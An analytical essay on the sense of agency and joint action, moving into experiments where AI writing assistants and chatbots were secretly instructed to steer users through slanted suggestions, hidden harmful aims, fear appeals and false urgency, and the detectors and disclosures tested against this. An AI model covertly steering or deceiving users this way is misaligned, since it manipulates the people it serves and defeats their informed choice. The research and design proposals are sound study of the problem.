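Reimer's *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis* discusses an influential experiment that Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley published in 1999. A student and a confederate posing as another volunteer put their fingers on a small board mounted on a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 toys, stopping every half-minute or so. After each stop, the student marked a point on a line that ran from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", and the researchers converted the mark into a percentage.

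On most trials the confederate let the student stop the cursor wherever she liked. On four trials the confederate had secret instructions to stop it on a particular toy. The student heard that toy's name through headphones 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it.

On average, the 51 students rated the forced stops 52% intended and the free stops 56%. Ratings of forced stops rose as high as 65% when students had heard the toy's name shortly before the stop. Wegner and Wheatley concluded that people feel they willed an action when a fitting thought comes just before it and they can see no other cause. They also concluded that the experience of conscious will is an illusion, because unconscious processes produce both the thought and the action.

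Reimer rejects this larger conclusion. Both people were pushing the board, so a student couldn't easily tell whose push had stopped it. Reimer thinks that the students misjudged how much their hands had contributed to a joint movement, and that the experiment doesn't show they felt their thoughts cause anything. Reimer also reports the philosopher Sven Walter's complaints that the statistical evidence is weak and the students' answers are ambiguous. The confederates sometimes failed to force a stop, which left only 27 to 40 usable answers for each timing.

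Reimer's reading makes the experiment more relevant to collaboration, since co-authors also judge their share in something they produced together. A rating of 52% does not indicate a strong feeling of control. But the students felt almost as much in control when the confederate chose the toy as when they chose the spot themselves, so their ratings would have been a poor guide to whether anyone was steering them.

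People can also make the opposite mistake and credit someone else with what they did themselves. In another experiment, Wegner and Fuller asked students to sense a partner's answers to yes-or-no questions through the partner's fingers, which rested on their own. The partner was a confederate who heard no questions. The students answered 87% of the easy questions correctly, so the knowledge must have been their own, yet they gave the partner 37% of the credit.

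### Acting under orders

People may rate their control dishonestly, for instance to avoid blame, so many researchers prefer an indirect measure. People who press a key and then hear a tone tend to experience the two as closer together in time than they were. Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported this effect in 2002 and called it intentional binding, because it reversed when the movement was involuntary. In a typical experiment, people estimate the gap in milliseconds, and researchers take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger feeling of agency.

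In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016), Caspar, Christensen and colleagues used this measure to study obedience. They recruited 60 women in pairs and analysed the estimates of 58. One woman in each pair could press one key to take five pence from her partner or another to take nothing. In a second group, she earned the five pence by giving her partner a painful electric shock. A tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds after each press. For 60 trials she chose freely while the experimenter looked away, and for another 60 the experimenter stood beside her and told her which key to press. The partners then swapped roles.

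The women estimated the gap at 370 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 437 when they followed orders. The difference didn't depend on whether they harmed their partner on a given trial. In a second experiment, with 20 women, the averages were 366 and about 425 milliseconds. These women also rated their responsibility at 87% when they chose and 35% when they obeyed. Their brains responded less strongly to the tone when they were following orders.

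In the first experiment, the free choices always came before the orders so that the orders wouldn't influence the choices. Tiredness or practice might therefore explain part of the difference. Hearing an instruction also adds an event to the trial, which could itself affect how long the gap seems. In *Only giving orders*, a 2018 follow-up, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard again found that people estimated longer gaps under orders, and argued that the extra event can't be the whole explanation. In one of their experiments, people who gave the orders also showed a weaker sense of agency than people who acted freely, so an order may weaken both people's sense of agency.

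"Coercion" is a strong word for what happened in these experiments. The experimenter gave orders but didn't threaten anyone, and the volunteers had agreed to take part. They understood what each key did and could have refused to press it. So although they felt less in control of their actions, they probably could still form intentions for reasons and act on them. Caspar and colleagues say that their results do not legitimise the defence of "only obeying orders".

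### Human and computer partners

Obhi and Hall (2011) asked pairs of people to produce a tone by pressing a button, with one person going first and the other following immediately. The person who went first was more inclined to say they had caused the tone, but both showed binding. Obhi and Hall suggested that people who act together automatically form a "we" identity, so that each registers the effect as partly their own.

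In a companion experiment, *Sense of agency in joint action* (2011), Obhi and Hall separated a participant from a confederate with a curtain. The participant's action produced a tone 200 milliseconds later on every trial, but a coloured signal then indicated whose action had caused it. Binding occurred whichever person the signal indicated, although the signal changed who participants said was responsible. When a computer took the confederate's place, participants never showed binding, even when they said that they had caused the tone. Obhi and Hall inferred that working with a computer inhibits the processes behind the background feeling of agency. Le et al. (2026) cite a related 2019 study by Sahaï and colleagues, in which people felt some agency over a human partner's actions but not a computer's.

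These findings come from very simple tasks, and sharing a button-pressing task with a computer is very different from discussing a draft with an assistant. They therefore don't rule out that people can feel they are acting jointly with a machine.

Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, studied a task closer to instructing an assistant. In their first experiment, 36 online participants pressed a key that caused a beep. A synthetic voice then named a direction, and a square moved that way. In half the trials, participants chose the direction with an arrow key. In the other half, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. Participants showed binding between the key press and the beep, but not between the voice and the square's movement.

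In the second experiment, 50 people played a small game. The computer's voice now responded directly to the key press, and a ghost moved left or right to win or lose ten points. After removing three people's data, the researchers found binding between the key press and the voice but not between the voice and the ghost's movement. Choosing the direction made no significant difference to the time estimates. But when asked whether they had caused the ghost to move, people mostly said yes if they had chosen the direction and no if the computer had.

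The finding of no binding for the final outcome is less certain than it sounds. Didion and colleagues calculated the estimate they would expect for a gap of each length and measured how far people's estimates departed from it. These departures average roughly zero across the experiment, so if people estimate one gap as shorter than expected, they will almost inevitably seem to estimate the other as longer. The researchers say that the raw errors showed a similar pattern, but the experiment had no passive movement to compare them with. The results support the weaker conclusion that binding was stronger for the computer's reply than for the final outcome it produced. Even this difference might partly reflect how people time a spoken word compared with a key press.

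The spoken judgements are easier to interpret, and they were right, since the people who chose the direction determined where the ghost went and those who pressed the space bar did not. But anyone could see whether the ghost went where she had pointed it. Didion and colleagues recommend designing systems that make people stop and reflect on their responsibility for what a computer does on their instructions, which is sensible if people have the information they need. In the report case, a person who pauses over the one-sided draft would still not know that supplier A is cheaper, and might become more confident that she had decided on the merits.

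### Doubts about the time measure

Researchers disagree about whether binding has anything to do with intention. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), Suzuki and colleagues used virtual reality to compare people who pressed a button with people who watched a virtual hand press it. Both conditions produced the same amount of binding. They concluded that people may perceive two events as closer together in time simply because they believe one caused the other.

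Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, tried to repeat this result in three experiments with 26 people each, and failed every time. In each experiment, people gave shorter estimates on average when they pressed the button than when they watched a hand press it: 271 versus 335 milliseconds in the first, 315 versus 351 in the second, and 378 versus 410 in the third, which copied the original procedure most closely. They tentatively attribute the different results to less precise hand-tracking equipment in the earlier study, and conclude that binding does depend on intention.

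The same year, Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*. They compared voluntary movements, movements imposed on the person, and outside events that involved no movement. People's time estimates were no shorter after voluntary movements than after imposed ones, but estimates after both kinds of movement were shorter than after outside events.

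The two 2024 results may be compatible. Wiesing and Zimmermann's participants moved when they pressed the button and kept still when they watched, so the conditions differed in movement as well as intention. If movement itself shortens the apparent gap, that would explain both results. It wouldn't explain why Caspar and colleagues found longer estimates under orders, since their participants pressed the keys in both conditions.

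Binding also doesn't correspond well to people's reports of agency. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* reports no significant correlation between binding and scores on an agency questionnaire, either among patients or in the comparison group. Wiesing and Zimmermann cite evidence that the two usual ways of measuring binding, estimating a time gap and reading a clock hand, don't correlate with each other either. This could help explain why Obhi and Hall, who used a clock, found no binding with a computer partner, whereas Didion and colleagues, who asked for estimates, found binding for the computer's reply.

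A difference of 67 milliseconds therefore does not measure how much agency somebody has lost. The direct ratings in Caspar and colleagues' second experiment are better evidence that people felt less responsible under orders, even if some participants were partly excusing themselves.

### Feeling in control while being steered

Even without the evidence from binding, there is a case for separating the sense of agency from agency, because a person can feel in control while someone steers her, or feel little control while she exercises her agency. Wegner and Wheatley's students said that stops someone else had chosen were partly their own, and the women who followed orders denied much of the responsibility for key presses they could have refused to make.

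Magicians exploit the first possibility. In the criss-cross force, a spectator cuts the deck wherever she likes but always gets the card that was originally on top. An assistant could similarly ask a person which criteria matter most to her, then recommend supplier B whatever she answered. She would correctly remember being consulted, but her answer would have had no effect on the recommendation.

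Ranking the four kinds of steering in the report case by how much control the person feels might even put them in the wrong order. An open argument for B could make her feel cornered, especially if she had hoped to choose A and couldn't find a reply. The one-sided draft would probably put no pressure on her at all. Yet the draft hides a reason she needs, whereas she can test the reasons in the argument. It is useful to know that a company's users say they feel in control of its assistant, but this can't establish that the assistant isn't steering them.

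A weak feeling of control needn't mean that something has gone wrong. Didion and colleagues describe earlier research, partly by Coyle, in which a high level of computer assistance reduced people's sense of agency even when it helped them reach their goals. A person who delegates a tedious task may be glad not to feel involved in every step. But this may cause problems later if she has to answer for the result, because people who don't feel responsible for a recommendation may check it less carefully.

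### Whether partners owe each other notice

Some experiments study people's feelings of control over their own actions, while others ask people to judge someone else's actions, usually after reading a short story about two characters. Philosophers who use such stories have generally reported only their own reactions and their colleagues'.

Javier Gomez-Lavin and Matthew Rachar tested whether a wider group thinks partners in a joint action have obligations to each other. In experiments published in 2019, readers who judged that two characters were acting together also tended to judge that either should tell the other before leaving, and that one who left without doing so could be held to account. This counts against theories, such as Bratman's, on which joint action doesn't in itself involve obligations. In 2022 they tested Gilbert's stronger claim that a partner needs the other's permission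 to leave, and found no evidence that readers agreed. They concluded that the everyday idea of acting together includes obligations, but weaker ones than Gilbert describes.

Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2023) try to answer several objections from the philosopher Guido Löhr in *Response to Löhr*. Löhr suggested that readers might only be thinking of politeness, which Bratman could accept. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar reply that if acting together always creates a justified demand for politeness, then joint action involves obligations after all, but that Bratman's view survives if only some joint actions create that demand.

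Löhr also proposed that readers might have taken the question about permission in a moral sense, whereas Gilbert's obligations aren't moral. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar say they deliberately left the kind of obligation open. They add that Gilbert herself argues by telling a story and expecting readers to recognise the obligation in it, so she can't easily say that ordinary readers are unable to see it. This is a good reply because it holds her theory to a standard she has accepted.

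Another objection was that a duty is too weak to be an obligation if you can meet it just by saying you are leaving. But a warning can matter a good deal. If Tom tells Ana on Friday that he won't be painting on Saturday, she can find someone else to hold the ladder. A duty to warn lets partners plan around each other's decisions, while a duty to seek permission would give each some control over what the other decides. Readers who accept only the duty to warn seem to want partners to be open with each other but free to leave. This doesn't show what they would say about a partner who stays and lies.

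Löhr's last objection was that the earlier experiments had asked whether the person leaving would "have to" seek permission, which may sound stricter than "should". Gomez-Lavin and Rachar recruited 101 adults online and asked the question again with "should". About half read a story about a minimal joint action, and the rest read one that involved a promise. Everyone also rated to what extent the two characters were acting together. The table gives the average ratings, on scales from 0 to 6, alongside those from 2022.

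| Story | Wording | People | Acting together | Should seek permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal joint action | "Have to" (2022) | 52 | 2.71 | 1.48 |
| Minimal joint action | "Should" (2023) | 44 | 2.55 | 0.89 |
| Promise | "Have to" (2022) | 54 | 3.13 | 2.59 |
| Promise | "Should" (2023) | 57 | 3.02 | 3.42 |

The change of wording made no significant difference to the ratings for either story. The groups had about 50 people each and were recruited at different times, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect. Ratings for the promise story did move in the direction Löhr expected. Ratings for the minimal story moved the other way, so the wording is unlikely to explain why readers saw so little need for permission.

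A more serious problem with using these figures against Gilbert is that readers of the minimal story rated the characters below the middle of the scale for acting together. If readers didn't think the two were acting together, she can agree that neither needed permission to leave. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar chose this story because Gilbert's claim covers every joint action, however slight, and a minimal case adds the fewest other sources of obligation. But a case this minimal may not count as joint action. The promise story supports their view better. Readers rated its characters only slightly higher for acting together but were much more inclined to say that permission was needed, which suggests that the promise created the obligation.

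### What ordinary judgements can establish

Gomez-Lavin and Rachar argue that a theory meant to explain actual human sociality should at least account for how people ordinarily understand it, though they don't think a survey can refute a philosophical theory. A theorist can account for the ordinary understanding by revising the theory, explaining the survey answers in some other way, or arguing that the ordinary understanding is mistaken. Surveys can also show whether a philosopher's reaction to a case is unusual. A larger sample would show, for instance, whether most people share Butterfill's view of the two gangsters who walk at gunpoint.

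The method suits the disputed cases of force and fraud. Researchers could tell one group of readers that the motorway really is closed and another that the driver invented the closure to get her companion on to the train. Each group could say whether the two travelled together, whether they cooperated, whether the driver manipulated her companion and whether she wronged him. If most readers of the second story said that the two travelled together but didn't cooperate, this would support Salomone-Sehr's account of the everyday notion. It would matter less to Blomberg and Malmqvist, who can define their psychological notion to fit their explanation.

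Asking the questions separately matters because a reader who thinks someone behaved badly may deny that he was cooperating just to express disapproval. Varying whether the lie turned out well for the companion would help show how much of the answer reflects moral judgment.

Even in a carefully designed survey of this kind, participants know about the lie only because the story mentions it, so they are judging how to describe facts they have been given. A real person who wonders whether a partner has undermined her agency is usually unsure of the facts themselves. She needs to know what the partner hid and whether she would have chosen differently without the influence, and survey responses can't establish either.

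Ordinary judgements could also be consistent and still rest on a confusion. If Byrnes is right about the ordinary concept of manipulation, a survey would accurately record a mistaken picture of free will. To find out whether an influence changes what people choose, researchers have to expose some people to it and not others, then compare their choices.

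## Experiments in which an AI system steers the person it is helping

Several research groups have run such comparisons with AI assistants. In some, a person and an assistant wrote a text together. In others, people asked for advice from a chatbot that the researchers had given a hidden aim.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

The later co-writing studies build on an experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote without help. Everyone else used an editor that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and they could accept a suggestion one word at a time. GPT-3 wrote the suggestions. In one group, a hidden instruction made it argue that social media is good for society, and in the other, that it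 is bad.

Another 500 people judged the posts sentence by sentence. The control group argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Each assistant moved the average opinion in the posts by about half a standard deviation. The effect on the opinions people gave in a survey after the task was smaller, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. In that survey, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group.

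The experiment had no balanced assistant for comparison, but the two assistants moved people in opposite directions, which help with writing alone can't explain. People also didn't just accept whatever appeared in order to finish quickly. They wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole. Among those who spent four to six minutes on the task, the posts still differed by about a third of a standard deviation.

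*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, published in *Science Advances*. The first tested whether an AI assistant's suggestions influenced people simply by telling them things they hadn't considered. The researchers asked 1,485 people to write about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone as a control group, some used an assistant whose suggestions favoured testing, and some read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing alone. On a five-point scale, the people who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than the control group. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

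This comparison is the best evidence from co-writing that the content of the arguments doesn't explain the whole effect, but it doesn't show that the assistant bypassed anyone's reasoning. Writers may have thought harder about the arguments when the assistant supplied them, because they can skim a list but have to decide whether to accept a suggestion that appears in the middle of a sentence.

Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of writers who accepted no suggested words. These writers selected themselves, so they might differ from the control group in other ways. Most obviously, many may have disagreed with the assistant, since Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with an assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If so, the assistant should have had the most trouble changing these writers' attitudes.

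The second experiment measured the attitudes of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions now came from GPT-4 and leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. People who used the assistant moved from their earlier positions towards its view, but the control group did not. The researchers didn't test whether the change lasted for weeks or months.

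Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify the mechanism, but mentioned three possibilities. People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have written, to avoid the discomfort of inconsistency. They may infer what they think from what they find themselves writing. Or the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily when they answer the survey. Whether the influence respects a person's reasoning depends on which explanation is right. In the first two cases, people change their minds because they wrote something, which isn't a reason to think it true. In the third, they respond to real considerations but to a skewed selection of them, as with the one-sided draft about suppliers.

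### What the writers noticed

After the writing task, Jakesch and colleagues asked people whether the assistant's suggestions had been balanced and reasonable. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant noticed that its suggestions were one-sided, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. About a third of those who agreed and a fifth of those who disagreed thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument. In experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, most writers also called the suggestions balanced and denied that the assistant had influenced them.

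These answers come from questionnaires, which capture little of what happened while people were writing. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people immediately after they had written about social media with a slanted assistant. The researchers replayed each session on screen, paused it when a suggestion appeared, and asked what the writer had been thinking.

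Writers typically began by recalling their own experiences, then stopped composing to read a suggestion when it appeared. They often kept it if they agreed with it, or at least didn't disagree. One writer had planned to focus on the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment, explaining that "no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong". The writers felt in control throughout because they could reject or edit anything.

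They were right about that, and they did exercise judgment. But they judged whether each sentence was acceptable, not whether it was what they most wanted to say or what the assistant had left out. Someone could approve every sentence of the one-sided draft this way, since each one is true. The interviews therefore suggest that an assistant can steer a writer by choosing the question she answers, while leaving her free to answer it as she likes.

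Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People who saw suggestions about a topic were much more likely to write about it, even after accounting for the suggested text they had accepted. Part of this link may reflect the writer's influence on the suggestions, which continued whatever the writer had already typed. Someone who had begun a sentence about loneliness would tend to see suggestions about loneliness.

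People may also notice an assistant's influence and accept it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote political opinions with and without AI assistance, and 11,091 others read them without knowing which were assisted. Writers seemed more opinionated, more competent and more privileged when they used assistance. They objected to many of these distortions, but still preferred the assisted text after the researchers pointed the distortions out. People were less willing to accept text from models that the researchers trained on the data to reduce the distortions.

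These writers did not necessarily consent to having their opinions distorted, since they had to choose between whole texts and may have put up with an exaggerated opinion for the sake of better prose. Their choice also affected readers, who were more persuaded by AI writing when it distorted more. In the report case, the employer who reads the recommendation would be in the same position as these readers and wouldn't have agreed to anything.

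### When warnings help

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants before they started writing that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately after they finished. Neither measure reduced the shift in attitudes.

This result complicates tests that judge whether an influence is manipulative by whether it would survive disclosure. The assistant's influence survived disclosure, but that isn't enough to pass Breakey's sunlight test, which requires the person to understand the influence and consent to it. A person who hears that an assistant is biased doesn't learn from this which ideas it will suggest, or how writing them down may affect her.

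Warnings seem to work better in conversation. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT talked to people about misconceptions they held. It was less persuasive when they had been led to think it was politically biased. But the people who resisted it kept their misconceptions. A warning that makes people harder to persuade can lead them to reject good arguments as well as bad ones, and the average change in opinion doesn't show which they rejected.

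### Advice with a hidden aim

A chatbot that gives advice can answer objections and change its approach, whereas the assistant in co-writing studies only offers words. Sabour and colleagues (2025) reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* that chatbots with hidden aims moved people towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. According to the summary of these results in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), a hidden aim alone was nearly as effective as one combined with explicit psychological strategies.

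*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger evaluation from Google DeepMind, also compared a model given only an aim with one given an aim and manipulative tactics. Its nine studies involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, investments and health supplements. About a third of the participants read one-sided information on cards. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to promote one option. For half of these participants, the model was also told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. For the other half, it was told not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

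The researchers measured participants' beliefs before and after, then offered them a chance to act, such as by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment to donate to a campaign or try a supplement. The campaigns, funds and supplements were invented, but participants believed their money was at stake.

In the policy studies, a separate AI model checked the conversations and found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies when the system was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it was not. Both versions changed people's beliefs more than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. In the investment studies, both versions again beat the cards on most measures, and the instruction to manipulate increased only one of them, the share of people whose existing preference grew stronger. In the health studies, the version without the instruction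 strengthened people's preferences less than the cards did. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures.

More than tripling the number of manipulative replies produced no detectable extra change in the policy studies. One explanation is that one-sided arguments caused most of the change and the tactics added little. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change, so these appeals may have put people off. But the model may also have used them when someone was already resisting, in which case the resistance would explain the smaller change.

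The cards, like the model, were one-sided, so comparing the two shows what conversation adds to one-sided text. This makes it hard to tell how much of the model's influence was unfair. Measuring what steering adds to honest advice would have required a group that talked to the same model with no hidden aim.

In a study called PUPPET, Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on subjects such as loneliness, overwork and investing. For some people, the chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as encouraging risky investments. For others, it had a hidden aim meant to benefit them, and for the rest it had no hidden aim. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot used a profile of the person, which gave six conditions.

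People moved an average of 15.7 points on a 100-point scale of belief, but this counts movement in either direction and in every condition, including those with no hidden aim. Taking direction into account, the typical change was close to zero. A harmful hidden aim doubled the odds that a person would move towards the belief that served it, which is a better measure of steering than the average movement.

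Shen and colleagues also ran the PUPPET conversations through several automatic detectors of deceptive or manipulative language, a popular way to look for manipulation. The scores had no significant relation to how far people's beliefs moved, except for a general rating of persuasiveness, which had a correlation of only 0.14. Language models that read the conversation and predicted the person's final belief did considerably better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46 for the change in belief. The detectors may still be good at finding manipulative tactics. But together with the DeepMind results, these findings suggest that how manipulative a conversation looks is a poor guide to how much it changes someone's mind.

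### Showing people the tactics as they happen

Williams-Ceci and colleagues wondered whether a warning has to appear alongside the influence to work. Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, using conversations about advice. All 488 participants talked to a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. After its third reply, 238 of them saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, they saw a tag on each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and could click to see the phrase involved, how it might affect them, and which hidden aim it served.

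People moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale without the disclosures and 3.3 points with them, a difference of half a standard deviation. People who saw the disclosures also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rated its advice as more biased and were less inclined to act on it. People's confidence in their final belief rose by about 11 points whether or not they saw the disclosures, so someone who feels surer after a conversation can't infer from this that it was fair.

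The 15.3-point figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence. Each person chose from a short list of the topics on which their belief and confidence had been lowest, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people repeat them. This would affect both groups equally, so it doesn't explain the 12-point difference between them.

The cause of that difference is less clear. The disclosures contained specific information people could use to reassess the advice, but also repeated statements that the chatbot was manipulating them. Participants may have discounted everything it said, or been reluctant to admit that it had influenced them. Smith and colleagues could have tested this by attaching similar notices to an honest adviser's advice. If people had resisted good advice just as much, the notices would have protected their beliefs without helping them reason.

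The conversations offer some evidence that people reasoned about the advice. The researchers classified all 1,927 messages from people who saw the disclosures. In 28.4% of them, people disputed the chatbot's claims, for instance by pointing out that its advice didn't fit their circumstances. In fewer than 5%, people challenged its motives, as when one person complained, "it feels like you are steering me to only that option". About 40% showed no resistance, and people who sent more messages of this kind tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim. That doesn't show that arguing back protected anyone, since people who already disagreed had more to argue about.

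The interface also had information that a real one would lack, because the chatbot chose its tactic before writing each reply and the interface read that choice directly. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels barely matched either researcher's. If an interface often mislabelled replies, people might learn to ignore it or to distrust good advice.

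### Covert and open persuasion compared

Two 2026 studies of AI persuasion seem to conflict. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied 3,160 people whose chatbot covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

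The results are compatible if AI persuades mainly by arguing. According to Akbulut and colleagues, earlier work by Hackenburg and others found that the amount of facts in a model's replies mattered more than tailoring the replies to the person. A chatbot that argues openly can present all its facts, while one that has to wait for the subject to come up and hide its purpose may have few chances to say anything about it. The comparison between 1 and 21 points is therefore between two whole methods of persuasion and doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy.

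The one-point result is also harder to reconcile with the larger effects of slanted writing assistants. One likely reason is that the eight-week study opposed views people already held, while Smith and colleagues picked topics people were unsure about, and Jakesch and colleagues avoided topics people had entrenched opinions on. Another likely reason is that people writing with an assistant put the slanted view into their own words. The person choosing between suppliers is undecided and writing with the assistant, so the co-writing results probably apply better to her case.

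The size of an effect clearly doesn't measure how badly someone was treated. Open argument had about 20 times the effect of covert argument, but the people whose minds it changed knew what the chatbot was trying to do and could dispute it. In the covert case, a chatbot worked against people's views for eight weeks without their knowledge. They could reasonably object to that even though their views barely moved.

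### What a changed choice can and cannot show

A randomised trial can show that an assistant changed people's choices, but this doesn't mean it bypassed their reasoning, because they might have changed their minds for good reasons. A trial that finds no change doesn't show that the assistant respected people either. The assistant may have tried to deceive them and failed, or it may have pushed some towards its aim and annoyed others into moving away from it, leaving the average unchanged.

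To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need evidence about the process. The studies differ in how much of this they collected.

| Study | Outcome | Awareness | How people decided | After disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Opinions in posts and in a survey | Asked about balance and influence | Recorded which suggestions they accepted | None reported |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Attitudes | Asked about balance and influence | Recorded whether they accepted suggestions | Attitudes after a debriefing |
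| Bhat and colleagues | Topics in essays | Interviews | Interviews with a replay | None reported |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Beliefs and actions | Ratings of the model's objectivity | Counted the model's tactics | None reported |
| Shen and colleagues | Beliefs and confidence | Asked how manipulative it seemed | Asked what had influenced them | Whether the hidden aim was wrong |
| Smith and colleagues | Beliefs, confidence and intention to act | Asked about bias and the chatbot's aim | Classified their messages | Ratings of the advice and intention to act |

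Akbulut and colleagues measure outcomes and what they call process, by which they mean the tactics in the model's replies. Those tactics may be objectionable in themselves, and counting them is useful, but the count doesn't show whether a particular person saw through an appeal to fear or accepted the model's view because of an accurate fact in the same reply. The findings on donations and opinions from Hackenburg and colleagues and from Velez and colleagues are also outcomes.

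None of these measures is the same as regret. Smith and colleagues came closest by revealing the chatbot's aim to everyone at the end and asking again whether they would act on its advice. Both groups then thought less of the advice, and on most measures the drop was larger among people who hadn't seen the disclosures, as one would expect if they had been relying on the chatbot's good faith. But people might also rate sound advice lower after learning that its source had been manipulative, so a lower rating doesn't prove that they had decided badly.

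### A design that would separate the two

A better trial would vary the facts about the suppliers as well as the assistant's method of influence. Participants could write the supplier recommendation with an assistant that favours B, and earn a bonus for choosing the supplier that is better for the employer by a stated standard of price and speed. The researchers would then know which supplier each participant has reason to choose. They would randomly assign the assistant's method, and separately set A's price so that A is the better choice for half the participants and B for the other half.

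A method that engages people's reasoning should lead them to choose B more often when B is better, whereas one that bypasses their reasoning should lead them to choose B about equally often whichever option is better. For each method, the researchers could subtract the share who choose B when A is better from the share who choose B when B is better. This table uses invented figures to show how the comparison would work.

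| Method | Choose B when B is better | Choose B when A is better | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced comparison | 85% | 15% | 50% | 70 points |
| Open argument for B | 90% | 40% | 65% | 50 points |
| One-sided facts | 66% | 64% | 65% | 2 points |

The open argument and the one-sided facts have the same average effect, so recording only the average would make them look equally influential. But people who heard the open argument still mostly followed the facts, although it led some of them to the wrong choice, while people who saw the one-sided draft chose B almost regardless of A's price because they didn't know that price. Adding a group without an assistant would show how much of any insensitivity to the facts is ordinary carelessness.

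Before revealing anything, the researchers would ask a random half of the participants to state A's price, give their reasons and say whether the assistant had favoured a supplier. The other half would skip these questions, because answering them might prompt people to look up what they had missed. The researchers would then tell everyone what the assistant had been trying to achieve and what it had left out. People who had worked with an honest assistant would receive a notice in the same format, to measure how much such notices make people distrust sound advice too.

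Finally, participants could change their recommendation, with the bonus still at stake, and say whether they regretted relying on the assistant. The researchers would compare these revised choices with those of people who had all the information from the start. If the two matched, disclosure would have undone the influence. If people who had written in favour of B still chose it more often than the fully informed group, the influence would have persisted after they learned of it, as seems to have happened when Williams-Ceci and colleagues debriefed their writers. The researchers could also ask participants, before and after disclosure, whether they and the assistant had written the report together and whether the assistant had cooperated.

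This design suits choices that can be judged against a fixed standard, but it can't show what happens when an assistant gradually changes what someone cares about. To study that, researchers would have to record people's priorities well in advance and track those priorities for months. The design would also miss some attempts at manipulation. If a participant sees through an invented deadline and picks the better supplier, her choice is as sensitive to the facts as anyone's, and only the assistant's messages would reveal that it had tried to mislead her.

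## What developers and the law demand of AI assistants, and how assistants behave

In most of those trials, the assistant favoured one side because the researchers had told it to. A company that sells an assistant could give it a similar instruction without telling users. Developers have published rules that limit this kind of influence, and the European Union bans some of it, but they differ on what makes it objectionable.

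### Developers' rules

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the latest version in October 2026. Its guidance now rests on five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases.

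The rule closest to the report case is older. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a 2025 announcement, says models should avoid steering users with an agenda. The 2025 rules counted concealing relevant facts, selective emphasis and psychological manipulation as steering. OpenAI therefore objects to an aim that isn't the user's. The rule forbids the one-sided draft and the invented deadline, but it allows the assistant to argue openly for supplier B if it recommends B because the evidence supports it. It doesn't make clear whether the assistant may write B into the draft as the default.

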